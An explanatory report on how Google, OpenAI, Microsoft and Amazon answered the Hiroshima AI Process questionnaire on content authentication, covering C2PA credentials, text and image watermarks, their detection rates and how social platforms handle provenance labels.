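# Content authentication and provenance disclosures in the first Hiroshima AI Process reports

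## What the questionnaire asks and what the technical terms mean

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) is an initiative on advanced artificial intelligence that the Group of Seven (G7) started in 2023, the year of its summit in Hiroshima. It produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop such systems. At the G7's request, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, then developed a way to monitor who applies the code and how. The result was a public questionnaire, which the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page dates to 7 February 2025. Participating organisations answer 39 questions about their own practices, and the OECD publishes the answers online. The questionnaire has seven parts, and the one on content authentication and provenance (the record of where a piece of content came from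 and how it changed) is the shortest, with two questions.

That part of the questionnaire is based on two of the eleven actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Action 7 calls on developers to deploy reliable authentication and provenance mechanisms, such as watermarking, "where technically feasible", so that users can identify AI-generated content. The text under that heading adds that the provenance data should identify the service or model that made the content, but need not include information about the user. Developers should also try to provide tools for checking whether a particular item came from their system, and should invest in research "as appropriate". The G7 also encourages labels or disclaimers that tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Action 10 encourages developers to help develop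 international technical standards, including for watermarking, and to use them where appropriate.

### The three questions and their qualifiers

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the form used in the first round, has three questions on content authentication and provenance. Question 5a asks what mechanisms, "if any", the organisation has put in place so that users know, "where possible and appropriate", when they are interacting with an advanced AI system it developed. Question 5b asks whether the organisation uses provenance detection, labelling or watermarking that enables users to identify AI-generated content, and if so how. It also asks about international technical standards or best practices. Question 6b, in the part on research, asks how the organisation collaborates on and invests in research into authentication and provenance.

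A filer can answer all three questions truthfully and still tell a reader very little. Because of the words "if any", "none" is a complete answer. Under "where possible and appropriate", the filer decides where a notice belongs and is not asked to list the places where it decided against one. Question 5a also covers only systems "developed by your organization", so a telephone company that runs its help desk on another firm's model could reasonably think the question does not apply to it.

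Question 5b has no such qualifiers, but a company can answer yes if it uses one watermark on one product. For example, a company might mark the pictures from its consumer app but not its text, its audio or anything that business customers generate through its programming interface. It could still correctly reply, "Yes, we apply an invisible watermark and support industry standards." The reader would not learn which products carry the mark, what share of the output is marked, how often the detector misses a marked picture, or how often it flags an unmarked one. The form also does not ask whether the provenance data identify the model or whether the public can use the detector, although Action 7 covers both. Filers were free to volunteer all of this, but the wording gave them no reason to.

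The OECD launched version 2.0 of the form in Paris on 28 May 2026 and demonstrated it on 2 June (OECD, 2026). Question 26 of the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* replaces question 5a and keeps the phrases "if any" and "where possible and appropriate". It adds checkboxes for a text or spoken disclosure, a persistent indicator such as a banner or chime, a label on AI-generated content, an explanatory page, access to provenance information, and a disclosure when a system acts on the user's behalf. Filers can use a free-text field to say whether a mechanism is only planned, in testing, or limited to certain products.

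Question 27 replaces 5b with a choice of yes, no or not applicable. Those who answer yes can tick "latent disclosure" (hidden provenance information), "manifest disclosure" (a visible label), detection tools, and the use of standards. The old research question is now a yes-or-no follow-up, so organisations that answer no to question 27 are no longer asked it. In the last follow-up, filers describe their mechanisms and "may also indicate" whether they have tested them against removal, tampering or circumvention. Questions 5a, 5b and 6b did not cover the robustness of provenance marks, and an answer on it is optional in the new form. Question 27 has the asterisk that marks required answers elsewhere in the form, but none of its follow-ups do.

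The new form makes it possible to count how many filers use hidden marks and how many use visible ones. It still doesn't require filers to list the covered products or report error rates.

### Who filed, and what the OECD checks

The *Reporting Framework* page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications dates the first 19 reports to April 2025. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Brookings Institution published in partnership with the Center for Democracy and Technology, dates them to the beginning of May. A twentieth report, from TELUS Digital in Canada, followed on 28 May. The OECD's analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (September 2025), is based on these 20 reports.

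Five organisations filed too late to be included in the OECD's September paper. According to the dates in the OECD's list of reports, they were Milestone (15 October), Amazon (31 October), Hitachi (13 November), ABEJA (18 November) and Infosys (29 December). They bring the first round to 25 reports. Later OECD web pages wrongly describe the paper as covering all 25, although it appeared before any of these five had filed. The paper's general findings therefore leave out Amazon, which matters particularly for provenance.

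By 30 November 2026 the list also held 35 reports under version 2.0. The OECD had published 31 of them on 2 October and four in November. Sixteen came from organisations that had filed in 2025. The other nine 2025 filers had not submitted a version 2.0 report. Four of these were AI21 Labs, Milestone, TELUS Digital and West Lake, a division of Palo Alto Research. The other five, Amazon, SoftBank, ABEJA, Preferred Networks and KYP.ai, were named in May among the more than 50 organisations that pledged to complete the new form. They may still do so, because the OECD accepts reports on a rolling basis and will use those that arrive by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis.

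The OECD does not check whether the answers are true. The disclaimer above the list states that the OECD does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publication and that filers alone are responsible for their accuracy. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, which sets out the rules for the trial of the new form, staff check whether the organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction, whether it has answered every question, and whether its links work. The OECD may remove an organisation from its public listing if the organisation turns out to have given inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its report, but it relies on others to find the discrepancy.

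Outsiders can sometimes check what a company says about provenance, though they have no way to check most statements about internal safety testing. Anyone who can generate a picture with a company's product can look inside the file for the metadata that the company says it attaches. An invisible watermark is harder to check because that requires access to the detector.

### Free text and comparison

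One of the framework's stated purposes was to allow comparison, but Bogen and colleagues found the first-round reports hard to compare. They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people in the AI field and interviewed some of those involved. The form set no length or structure, and reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Their table shows that company size did not predict length: Anthropic filed 10 pages, OpenAI 30 and Microsoft 60. Thirteen filers described company-wide practice, ten mixed that with material on particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. A third of the filers relied heavily on links to outside pages, and some reports gave a link instead of an answer, which is a problem if the company later rewrites the page. Most filers did not separate what they had already implemented from what they planned, and few gave figures such as error rates.

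According to the study, the wording of the questions is partly to blame. Many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?" and received a general yes. Question 5b takes this form.

The same study also defends the open form, because it lets very different organisations take part, including three with fewer than ten employees. With a uniform template, many of them could have faced questions that were irrelevant or impossible to answer. The University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2026) likewise lists the flexible, non-binding design as a reason to pay attention to the process, and values honest disclosure of current efforts above perfection. If the OECD had required detection error rates in 2025, it would probably have received fewer reports.

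The second round offers some evidence that filers will accept a more structured questionnaire. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (November 2026) counts 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026 on a form with far more boxes to tick, against 25 in all of 2025. The evidence is weak because the OECD had also simplified the form, aimed it at smaller firms and collected pledges in advance. The case for free text also seems weaker for provenance than for, say, corporate governance, because whether a given product marks its images is a narrow factual question that a small firm can answer as easily as a large one.

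### How a Content Credential works

Several filers answer question 5b by naming C2PA, an open technical standard published by an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The body is also called C2PA, and metadata in the standard's format are called Content Credentials. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a realistic picture of a flooded street and saves the file. If the company behind the chatbot uses Content Credentials, the following happens.

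1. The company's software writes a set of statements about the file: that a generative model made it, which product that was, and when.
2. The software computes a hash of the image. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the data, and a change to even one pixel produces a different string. With the hash among them, the statements fit this picture and no other.
3. The software signs the statements with a secret cryptographic key that the company holds. A certificate from a third party links the key to the company's name. The signed package, called a manifest, goes into the file alongside the image data.
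4. A person who later receives the file opens it in a program that supports the standard. The program calculates the hash afresh and compares it with the stored one, checks the signature, and checks whether the certificate comes from an issuer that it trusts. If everything matches, it displays the statements.

The first three steps are now routine engineering. SoftwareSeni's *How to Build C2PA Signing Into a Cloud Media Pipeline*, a developers' guide, points to open-source implementations from the German broadcaster ARD and from CBC/Radio-Canada. If the person brightens the picture in an editing program that also supports C2PA, the program can add a second signed manifest that refers to the first, so the file carries a short record of its history.

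A successful check shows who signed the statements and that the file has not changed since, but the reader still has to trust that the signer's statements are true.

The manifest can be lost because it is attached to the file, not embedded in the picture itself. A social network may discard the metadata when it compresses an upload, and a screenshot creates a new file that never had any. The reader sees no warning in either case. Tampering is detectable because the hash no longer matches, but an image whose credential has been removed looks the same as one that never had a credential. A missing credential is therefore no evidence that a picture is real. Microsoft and Amazon describe a partial remedy, in which a watermark in the picture links to a stored copy of the lost credential.

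### Watermark, label and notice

A watermark is a signal in the content itself. For the flooded street, the generator would slightly change the values of many pixels, in a pattern that viewers don't notice but a detector can find. Because the pattern is in the pixels, copies contain it too, including screenshots. Google says its watermark, SynthID, is designed to survive cropping and editing, according to The Mainstream's *Google and OpenAI expand AI content verification efforts*.

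A watermark usually carries much less information than a credential, often little more than "this came from our system". Detection is a statistical test of whether the pattern is strong enough to count, so it will sometimes miss a marked picture or flag an unmarked one. A claim to use watermarks means little without the rates of both errors. Who holds the detector also matters. The press-industry standards body IPTC (2026), commenting on the European Union's code of practice for AI-generated content, notes that anyone checking a picture must for now try each company's detection system in turn. Signatories to the EU code are asked to fix this by 2 February 2027.

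A visible label is a mark that people can read without any tool, such as the words "AI-generated" in the corner of the flooded street or in a caption below it. It reaches everyone who sees the picture, but anyone can crop it out. A label can also be an assertion with no proof attached. The W3C AI Content Disclosure Community Group's *AI Content Disclosure for HTML*, a proposal for marking up web pages, distinguishes declarations that rest only on the author's word from C2PA's signed claims, which are bound to the file. Labels and signed claims can work together, as when a website reads a credential and displays a label based on it. The advertising disclosure rules from IAB (2026), the online advertising industry's trade body, include a metadata field that records whether somebody applied a label.

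An interaction notice tells people that they are talking to an AI system. In the flooded street example, it is a line in the chat window, not a mark on the picture. The person who asked for the picture hardly needs a label on it, but people who come across it a week later in a news feed do, because they never saw the chat window. Question 5a covers the notice and question 5b covers the other three. The two subjects are easy to confuse, and version 2.0 makes them easier to confuse because the boxes under question 26, on interaction, include labels for AI-generated content and, as an example of a persistent indicator, a watermark. A filer that ticks those boxes may have described marks on its output without saying whether it tells people that they are talking to an AI system.

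## Google and OpenAI

Google and OpenAI filed within three days of each other in April 2025, and both answered question 5b with specific techniques and products. Google relied mainly on watermarks and OpenAI mainly on signed metadata. By the end of 2026 OpenAI was putting Google's watermark on its own images and audio, and Google's chatbot could read signed metadata. Neither company gave a figure in its 2025 report for how well its marks worked.

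### Google's answers of April 2025

In its answer to question 5a, Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists interstitials (screens that appear before a user reaches a service), help pages such as the Gemini chatbot FAQ, and disclaimers reminding people that the output may be wrong and that they should check it. Google also points to its guidance on explaining AI decisions and to a case study on disclosure that it published with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit.

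Google names only Gemini there, and people who open a chatbot app mostly know what they are talking to. Notices matter more where the AI is less obvious, such as in an automated phone call or a drafted reply inside another service, but Google doesn't list any such places. A disclaimer about accuracy is meant to tell people how far to trust the output, and only implies that a machine produced it.

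The answer to 5b is more concrete. Google says it had extended SynthID, which previously watermarked only images and audio, to text and video from the Gemini app and website. It describes "About this image", a feature that shows how other sites use and describe a picture, what metadata the file has, and whether the pixels contain a SynthID watermark. It had also released the code of its text watermark for any developer to use. Google had joined the C2PA steering committee and was implementing the latest version of the standard in Search, Ads and YouTube.

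Google's support for the C2PA standard in Search, Ads and YouTube can help users read credentials that a file already has, since much of the content there comes from third parties. Google did not report that Gemini attached Content Credentials to the images it made, and the watermark is the only mark it reported for its own AI images.

Google fairly calls its watermarking tools "nascent and case-specific", but it gives no detection rate, false alarm rate or share of output marked. The only public checking tool in the answer works on images, not text or audio. In its answer to 6b, Google mostly repeats the C2PA material, but adds that developers can use the free code to recognise text from their own models. The benefit is limited because each developer marks text with its own secret key, so a detector with Google's key won't recognise another company's text.

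### How SynthID marks text

A text watermark has to be carried by the choice of words, because text has no pixels to alter. SynthID therefore uses the randomness already involved in how a language model writes. The model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities.

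Suppose a sentence begins "The rain that night was", and the model gives "heavy" and "relentless" a probability of 50% each. Google DeepMind's researchers published their method in the journal *Nature* in October 2024. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The software combines a secret key with the last few tokens and calculates a score of 0 or 1 for each possible next word. Without the key, the scores look random. Say "heavy" gets 1 and "relentless" gets 0.
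2. The software draws two words from the model's probabilities, not one. It may draw the same word twice.
3. The word with the higher score goes into the text. "Relentless" now appears only if both draws produce it, so its chance falls to 25%, and the chance of "heavy" rises to 75%.
4. For the next word the preceding tokens have changed, so the software calculates new scores.

The real system draws more candidates and runs several rounds, like a knockout tournament. The key favours "heavy" in some places and "relentless" in others, and over many passages the two effects cancel out. To check a passage, someone with the key recalculates the score of each word and takes the average, which is higher for marked text than for ordinary text, where it is about one half because the author did not know the scores.

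Detecting AI text by how closely it resembles what a given model would write works less well, as the blogger Sean Goedecke explains. It would produce too many false alarms, because a person is far more likely to accidentally write like a chatbot than to reproduce a secret pattern. Running all of a company's models over each text would also cost too much.

The watermark is harder to detect in text that is short, factual or rewritten. A short passage has too few words for the average score to be reliable, just as ten tosses of a fair coin will give eight or more heads about once in 18 attempts. In factual text, the model has little choice of words. If it gives "Paris" a probability of 99%, even a key that favours another word only raises that word's chance from 1% to about 2%, so the text is almost the same as it would be without a watermark. Rewriting replaces words that the key selected with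 words that it didn't, and each replacement also changes the scores of the next few words, since these depend on the tokens before them.

In a live test reported in the *Nature* paper, Google sent a random share of requests to a watermarked version of Gemini and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across nearly 20 million responses. This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't make the answers worse, but it doesn't show how often a detector finds the mark after people have edited the text and posted it elsewhere, which readers of the HAIP report would need to know.

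### OpenAI's answers of April 2025

OpenAI's only substantial answer on provenance in its filing of 15 April 2025 is to question 5b. For 6b, it only refers to 5b. For 5a, it refers to 5b and adds that its usage policies require developers who build on its models to disclose that a chatbot or other automated system is AI, unless this is obvious from the context.

That rule covers many more products than OpenAI's own, and in this respect the answer goes further than Google's. But the rule binds other companies, and OpenAI doesn't say how it checks compliance or how often it finds breaches. For OpenAI's own products, the answer refers only to 5b, which covers marks on output rather than notices.

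Under 5b, OpenAI reports that it adds Content Credentials to images from DALL·E 3 and GPT-4o image generation and to videos from Sora. Audio from Voice Engine, its custom voice product, has an inaudible watermark. OpenAI describes this watermark as hard to remove but gives no test results. It had also developed visible watermarks for Sora. OpenAI mentions that it sits on the C2PA steering committee and on a synthetic content task force at NIST, the US standards agency. It also lists a $2 million fund with Microsoft for education about AI, which doesn't help people identify a file's origin.

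OpenAI names the product each mark applies to, so an outsider could check much of this answer and see what it omits. OpenAI says the audio watermark covers Voice Engine but doesn't mention ChatGPT's spoken replies. It doesn't mention text at all, although ChatGPT was best known for writing.

### The text watermark that OpenAI held back

Eight months before OpenAI's filing, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company's text watermark and detector had been ready for about a year, and that the company was divided over releasing the watermark. According to The Verge's summary of the report, *OpenAI won't watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, some ChatGPT users had said they would use the product less if it had watermarks.

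OpenAI's own explanation cited technical limits and fairness. In a post quoted in BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool*, the company called the watermarking method highly accurate and said it held up against local changes such as paraphrasing. But anyone could defeat it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to insert a special character between all the words and then deleting the characters. OpenAI also worried that a watermark could stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid.

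The fairness concern is serious, because detecting a watermark doesn't show how much of the thinking was the writer's own. The argument that people can circumvent watermarks is weaker, because a mark that determined people can remove may still be useful for the many who never try. OpenAI was attaching Content Credentials to its images, although a screenshot removes those with even less effort.

Leaving the text watermark out of the HAIP report did not make OpenAI's answer to 5b false, because that question covers what an organisation uses and OpenAI wasn't using the watermark. But question 6b covers research into authentication and provenance, and a finished but unreleased watermark would have been an obvious thing to describe there. Without it, readers of the report could not tell whether OpenAI had no way to mark text or had one and had decided not to use it.

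### OpenAI adopts SynthID

On 19 May 2026 OpenAI announced that images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its programming interface (API) would have a SynthID watermark as well as Content Credentials. The watermark is a backup for files that lose their metadata, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

OpenAI's *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) dates the company's C2PA membership to 2024, and its HAIP filing listed its seat on the C2PA steering committee. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* was therefore wrong to report, thirteen months after that filing, that OpenAI was "formally joining" C2PA. The new step in May 2026 was C2PA conformance, which OpenAI says gives other platforms a trusted way to read and pass on its credentials.

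OpenAI also opened a public page where anyone can upload an image and check it for both marks. On 31 July it added audio, along with an API that lets organisations build the check into their own systems. The page checks only for OpenAI's marks and gives no verdict if it finds none.

OpenAI also explains on its help page that a mark shows that one of its tools probably processed the file, but not to what extent. A real photograph retouched with ChatGPT could therefore give the same positive result as an entirely generated scene.

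### Google's wider checks

Google built checks for its SynthID watermark into products that people already use. *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that users can upload a picture to Gemini and ask whether Google's AI made or edited it. At that point Google had watermarked over 20 billion pieces of content and was testing a separate detection portal with journalists. TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* (2026) reports that Google extended the checks to Google Lens and to AI Mode in Search in May 2026. The Gemini app also began to read Content Credentials, with Search and Chrome to follow.

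By then, Google had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, according to *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026). These totals don't show what share of Google's output has the watermark, or how often the detector finds it in a picture that has passed through several apps.

More companies also began using SynthID. Massin (2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*. Indicator, a newsletter for online investigators, welcomed the new Google and OpenAI tools as useful to investigators and the public, but warned that watermarks and metadata have limits.

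Google has raised an objection to marking only AI content, which is what question 5b asks about. Announcing Content Credentials for its Pixel 10 phones, Google (2025) cited research on the "implied truth effect", in which people who see an AI label on some pictures wrongly conclude that the rest are real. The Pixel 10 camera therefore attaches credentials to ordinary photographs too. This seems right, but most genuine pictures will not have a credential for a long time.

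### The second reports and OpenAI's text watermark

Both companies filed again under version 2.0 of the form, and the OECD published the two reports on 2 October 2026. Google's covers the second quarter of the year and OpenAI's the third. On 5 October, just after this second round, OpenAI announced that it would start watermarking text, its largest change on provenance since 2025. It had said in July that it was working on provenance measures for text.

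The new watermark, textGrain, is OpenAI's response to the European Union's AI Act, which requires machine-readable marks on generated text. The table compares OpenAI's 2025 filing with its November 2026 help page.

| Content | April 2025 filing | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Content Credentials | Content Credentials and SynthID |
| Audio | Inaudible watermark on Voice Engine | SynthID on audio from ChatGPT and the API |
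| Video | Content Credentials and a visible watermark on Sora | None, as OpenAI has discontinued Sora |
| Text | Not mentioned | textGrain for ChatGPT in the EU; optional for API customers worldwide |
| PDF files | Not mentioned | Content Credentials on exports from supported tools |
| Public checking | Not mentioned | Images, audio and PDFs, but not text |

These rows have exceptions. OpenAI excludes some older API models that it plans to retire soon, and says watermark coverage on Microsoft's Azure cloud varies by model and type of content.

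Like SynthID, textGrain uses a secret key to influence the choice among likely next words, but its method differs. At each step, the software prepares several adjusted versions of the model's probabilities, which average out to the original ones. The key selects a version, and the software draws the next word from it. OpenAI says it wanted more control over the balance between detectability and variety in the answers, and that in its own tests textGrain detected a share of marked text similar to or higher than SynthID's.

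OpenAI gave detection rates at the launch, which neither company had done in its 2025 HAIP filing. It set the detector to flag about 1% of unmarked passages by mistake. At that setting, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token ones, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). Rates for mathematics were substantially lower.

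The watermark may be easier to detect in text about psychology than in text on other subjects. In a separate test, OpenAI translated 500 prompts on varied topics into all 24 official EU languages. Detection rates ranged from 42% for Romanian to 69% for Spanish, so the rate for English, one of the 24, was at most 69%. OpenAI can strengthen the watermark where detection is weak, and did so for the languages below 60%.

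Modest rewording greatly reduces detection. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports in *"AI가 쓴 글 식별한다"⋯오픈AI, EU 규제 맞춰 워터마크 도입* that, in 400-token passages, replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing a quarter cut it to 17%.

Suppose a university ran the detector on 1,000 essays of that length, of which ChatGPT had written 100. With no editing, it would correctly flag about 92 of those and wrongly flag about nine of the other 900. If the students who used ChatGPT had each replaced a quarter of the words, it would correctly flag only 17 and still wrongly flag nine, so about one in three flagged essays would be a false positive.

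OpenAI cites the risk of both kinds of error as its reason for keeping the text detector off the public web. Approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use it. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations, much as Google's filing had eighteen months before. The caution is reasonable given the numbers, but for now someone in the EU who receives a suspicious letter has no way to check it for a watermark, even though it may well contain one. A European Commission study (2026) calls existing techniques for marking text promising, and one of its five criteria is how easily people can verify a mark and interpret the result.

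## Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft filed on 15 April 2025, the same day as OpenAI, and Amazon followed on 31 October. Microsoft and Amazon both reported that some of their AI images had an invisible watermark as well as Content Credentials, a combination that OpenAI did not adopt for its images until May 2026. Microsoft said in its filing that the watermark may help recover a credential that a website has removed, which is one reason to use both. Ten months later, it published a study showing that this works only under narrow conditions.

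### Microsoft's answers of April 2025

In answer to question 5a, Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refers to the company's internal Responsible AI Standard, which requires its generative applications to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system. The report gives the example of Copilot in Bing, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, which shows a notice inside the product and cites sources so that users can check its answers.

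Like Google, Microsoft chose the example of a chatbot, where a notice is least needed. A better example elsewhere in the filing is Smart Impression, a tool for radiologists that drafts the summary of findings in a medical report. It displays a message that the draft contains AI-generated content and needs review. This notice is useful because a drafted paragraph looks much the same whether a radiologist or AI wrote it. Microsoft doesn't mention any notice for the patient.

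Microsoft's answer to question 5b is mostly about the 2024 elections. Two of its eight paragraphs describe marks on AI output. Much of the rest covers an accord on deceptive election content that Microsoft signed with 26 other companies, a website where candidates could report deepfakes, eight reports on foreign interference, and instructions to Microsoft's AI tools for handling questions about voting. Few of these measures would help someone tell whether a particular picture came from an AI system.

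Microsoft reports that by 2023 it was automatically attaching Content Credentials to all images that OpenAI's DALL·E models generated in five products: Azure OpenAI Service (which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models), Bing Image Creator, Copilot, Designer and Paint. In September 2024 it added an invisible watermark to all DALL·E images from Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft says the watermark survives common changes such as resizing and cropping, but gives no detection rate. It doesn't report a watermark for the other four products, so their images apparently had only the Content Credentials metadata.

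Microsoft also describes a pilot for marking genuine material. From March 2024, political campaigns in the EU and the United States, election authorities and selected newsrooms could add Content Credentials to their own content. A phone app made with the company Truepic signed photographs, video and audio at the moment of capture. A campaign could use this to prove that a recording was its own. But a forger can leave the credential off, so the method works against fakes only once audiences expect genuine material to have one. Microsoft doesn't say how many organisations took part.

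In its answer, Microsoft names no mark for text or synthetic speech, although Copilot produces both. Elsewhere in the filing, Microsoft describes a safeguard in Copilot Voice, the spoken version of the chatbot, that blocks speech that differs too much from the voices on offer. This makes it harder to imitate a real person, but it doesn't mark the audio as synthetic.

In its answer to question 6b, Microsoft cites its role in C2PA, which it co-founded in 2021 and has co-chaired since. It also announces a study of how well marks on images, video and audio withstand attack, separately and in combination.

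### How a watermark can recover a removed credential

Suppose a customer generates the picture of the flooded street through Azure and posts it on a website that discards metadata. A viewer can recover the credential only if several conditions are met.

| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The service signs the credential and hides an identifier in the pixels | A watermark that can hold an identifier, and a database that stores a copy of the credential under it |
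| The website strips the metadata | A watermark that survives whatever else the website does to the picture |
| A viewer runs a detector on the picture | Access to the right company's detector, and a reason to try that one |
| The detector looks up the identifier | A database that is online, still holds the record and accepts the query |
| The software compares the picture with the record | A file that still matches the hash in the credential |

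In its filing, Microsoft addresses the second row by discussing resizing and cropping, and touches on the third by mentioning "specialized tools" that can identify the watermark. It doesn't say who can use those tools or whether outsiders can query a database of stored credentials.

The last row is the hardest to satisfy. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft staff, treats a recovered credential as reliable only if the picture's hash matches the stored one. If the watermark leads to a record but the hashes differ, the file has changed since signing, and the comparison can't show whether someone shrank the picture or swapped a face. Resizing and cropping, which Microsoft's watermark is supposed to withstand, change the hash, as does the compression many websites apply to uploads.

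In those cases the watermark still leads to the right record, but the study recommends that public tools generally display only high-confidence results, because people might trust weaker ones too much. It suggests offering the weaker results to forensic investigators. Full recovery therefore works mainly for files that have lost their metadata but are otherwise unchanged. The claim in Microsoft's filing is accurate, since it says only that watermarks "can also help", but readers could easily expect more from them.

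### The study that Microsoft had announced

*Media Integrity and Authentication* is very probably the study announced in the filing. Microsoft dates its publication to February 2026. The subject and timing match, although the filing named Microsoft's Aether Committee as the leader and the published study credits another internal programme, LASER.

Young and colleagues considered pictures with a Content Credential, an invisible watermark and a fingerprint. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the picture. It stays the same after small changes to the picture, so software can use it to look for similar pictures in a database. Each of the three safeguards can pass, fail or be unavailable in several ways. The researchers listed 60 combinations of these results and rated 20 as high-confidence, meaning that the file is an exact copy of what the company signed.

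In 16 of those 20, the file still has its valid credential, so nobody needs the watermark. The table lists 22 combinations in which the credential is missing, and only two are high-confidence. These counts of possible outcomes don't show how often each occurs. The researchers expect that for now most files will fall into the worst category, usually because nobody signed them.

Even the good outcomes assume that a company generated and signed the picture in a secure data centre. On an ordinary PC, the owner can tamper with the signing program, so a valid signature may cover false statements.

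The study also examines what it calls reversal attacks, which make real pictures look synthetic or synthetic pictures look real. To discredit a genuine photograph, someone can use an AI tool to alter a trivial detail. The tool correctly records that AI edited the picture, but a checker that reports only "AI-generated or modified" can make viewers doubt the whole scene. OpenAI's public checking page can be misread in the same way. The researchers recommend showing viewers where the edit is, along with a small copy of the original. In the opposite attack, someone strips the marks from an AI image and signs it as a camera photograph with a stolen certificate. A checker will catch this if somebody has reported the theft and the list of trusted signers is up to date.

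The study largely excludes text. According to a footnote, Content Credentials suit only text in files that support metadata, such as PDFs and Office documents, and text watermarks are often unreliable. These limitations may explain why the filing doesn't cover text.

Microsoft co-founded C2PA, so it has an interest in the study's recommendation that platforms use C2PA credentials as the default basis for what they show the public. The technical argument is still sound, because a watermark designed to survive editing can't also prove that nobody has edited the file. California's AI Transparency Act requires marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. The researchers consider this standard unrealistic for legislation and cite experiments that removed watermarks almost completely with little loss of quality.

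The study gives no detection rate for Microsoft's own watermark. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* says it is unclear whether Microsoft will follow its own recommendations.

### What platforms do with credentials

In an answer on technical standards in its filing, Microsoft says that LinkedIn, the professional network it owns, automatically labels content that has C2PA credentials.

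Six months later, a newspaper test contradicted this for at least one video. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), journalists generated a clip with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that the file had Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. None of the eight kept the credentials or let users see them, including LinkedIn, which had said in 2024 that it would use the standard to label AI video. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was not real, in a description that viewers had to click to open. The test used a single clip, so it can't establish a failure rate.

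LinkedIn did better with images. Young and colleagues include screenshots of a picture, made with Microsoft Designer in February 2026, on several platforms. LinkedIn displayed the Content Credentials symbol automatically. In the examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, a label appeared after the uploader chose to add one. These are illustrations chosen by Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, but they involve a product named in Microsoft's filing.

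Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports a larger independent test, in which its journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, with labels on 67% of the items. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. All except Instagram had improved since Indicator's previous audit in October. LinkedIn did much better than in the newspaper's test.

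Part of the problem is that platforms look for different kinds of metadata. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, which dates the audit to March 2026, explains that Meta marked its AI images with a field from IPTC's own photo standard. Instagram recognised some of them, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Pinterest read the C2PA metadata in OpenAI's files but missed it in Google's, although both followed the same standard. Viewers may therefore see no sign of the credentials that a company accurately reports attaching.

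In the most recent test, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026) uploaded output from ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61% of the uploads that had standard provenance signals. They also commonly stripped the signals afterwards, so viewers who downloaded a labelled post often couldn't check the label against the original record. The 61% figure is not directly comparable with Indicator's, because the researchers used different tools and a different set of platforms.

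Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts and had experts examine 500 of them. Platforms had labeled only 33% of the deepfakes that the experts identified, in contexts such as politics and public health. These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. Better handling of credentials by platforms would not by itself get all such deepfakes labeled, since some may never have had credentials.

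### Amazon's answers of October 2025

Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) mainly covers Nova, a family of models that its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers to business customers through its Bedrock service.

Amazon answers question 5a in two sentences, saying that Nova models have provenance, watermarking and detection mechanisms that provide transparency to customers. These help to identify a model's output, which is the subject of 5b. Amazon doesn't mention any notice telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. This matters most for Nova Sonic, which generates speech, because someone who phones a help line built on it won't hear a "nearly imperceptible" watermark. The business running the help line may be better placed to tell callers, but Amazon cites no rule requiring such businesses to disclose the use of AI, whereas OpenAI,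 which also supplies models to other companies, did. Amazon's answer also doesn't mention its own voice assistant, Alexa.

Amazon's answer to 5b is more precise. The company joined C2PA's steering committee in September 2024, and it lists the marks for its image, video and speech models. The last row of the table adds the Nova text models, which Amazon discusses elsewhere in the filing.

| Model | Output | Invisible or inaudible watermark | Content Credentials |
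|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Canvas | Images | Yes | Yes |
| Titan Image Generator v1 and v2 | Images | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Nova Reel | Video | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Nova Sonic | Speech | Yes | Not mentioned |
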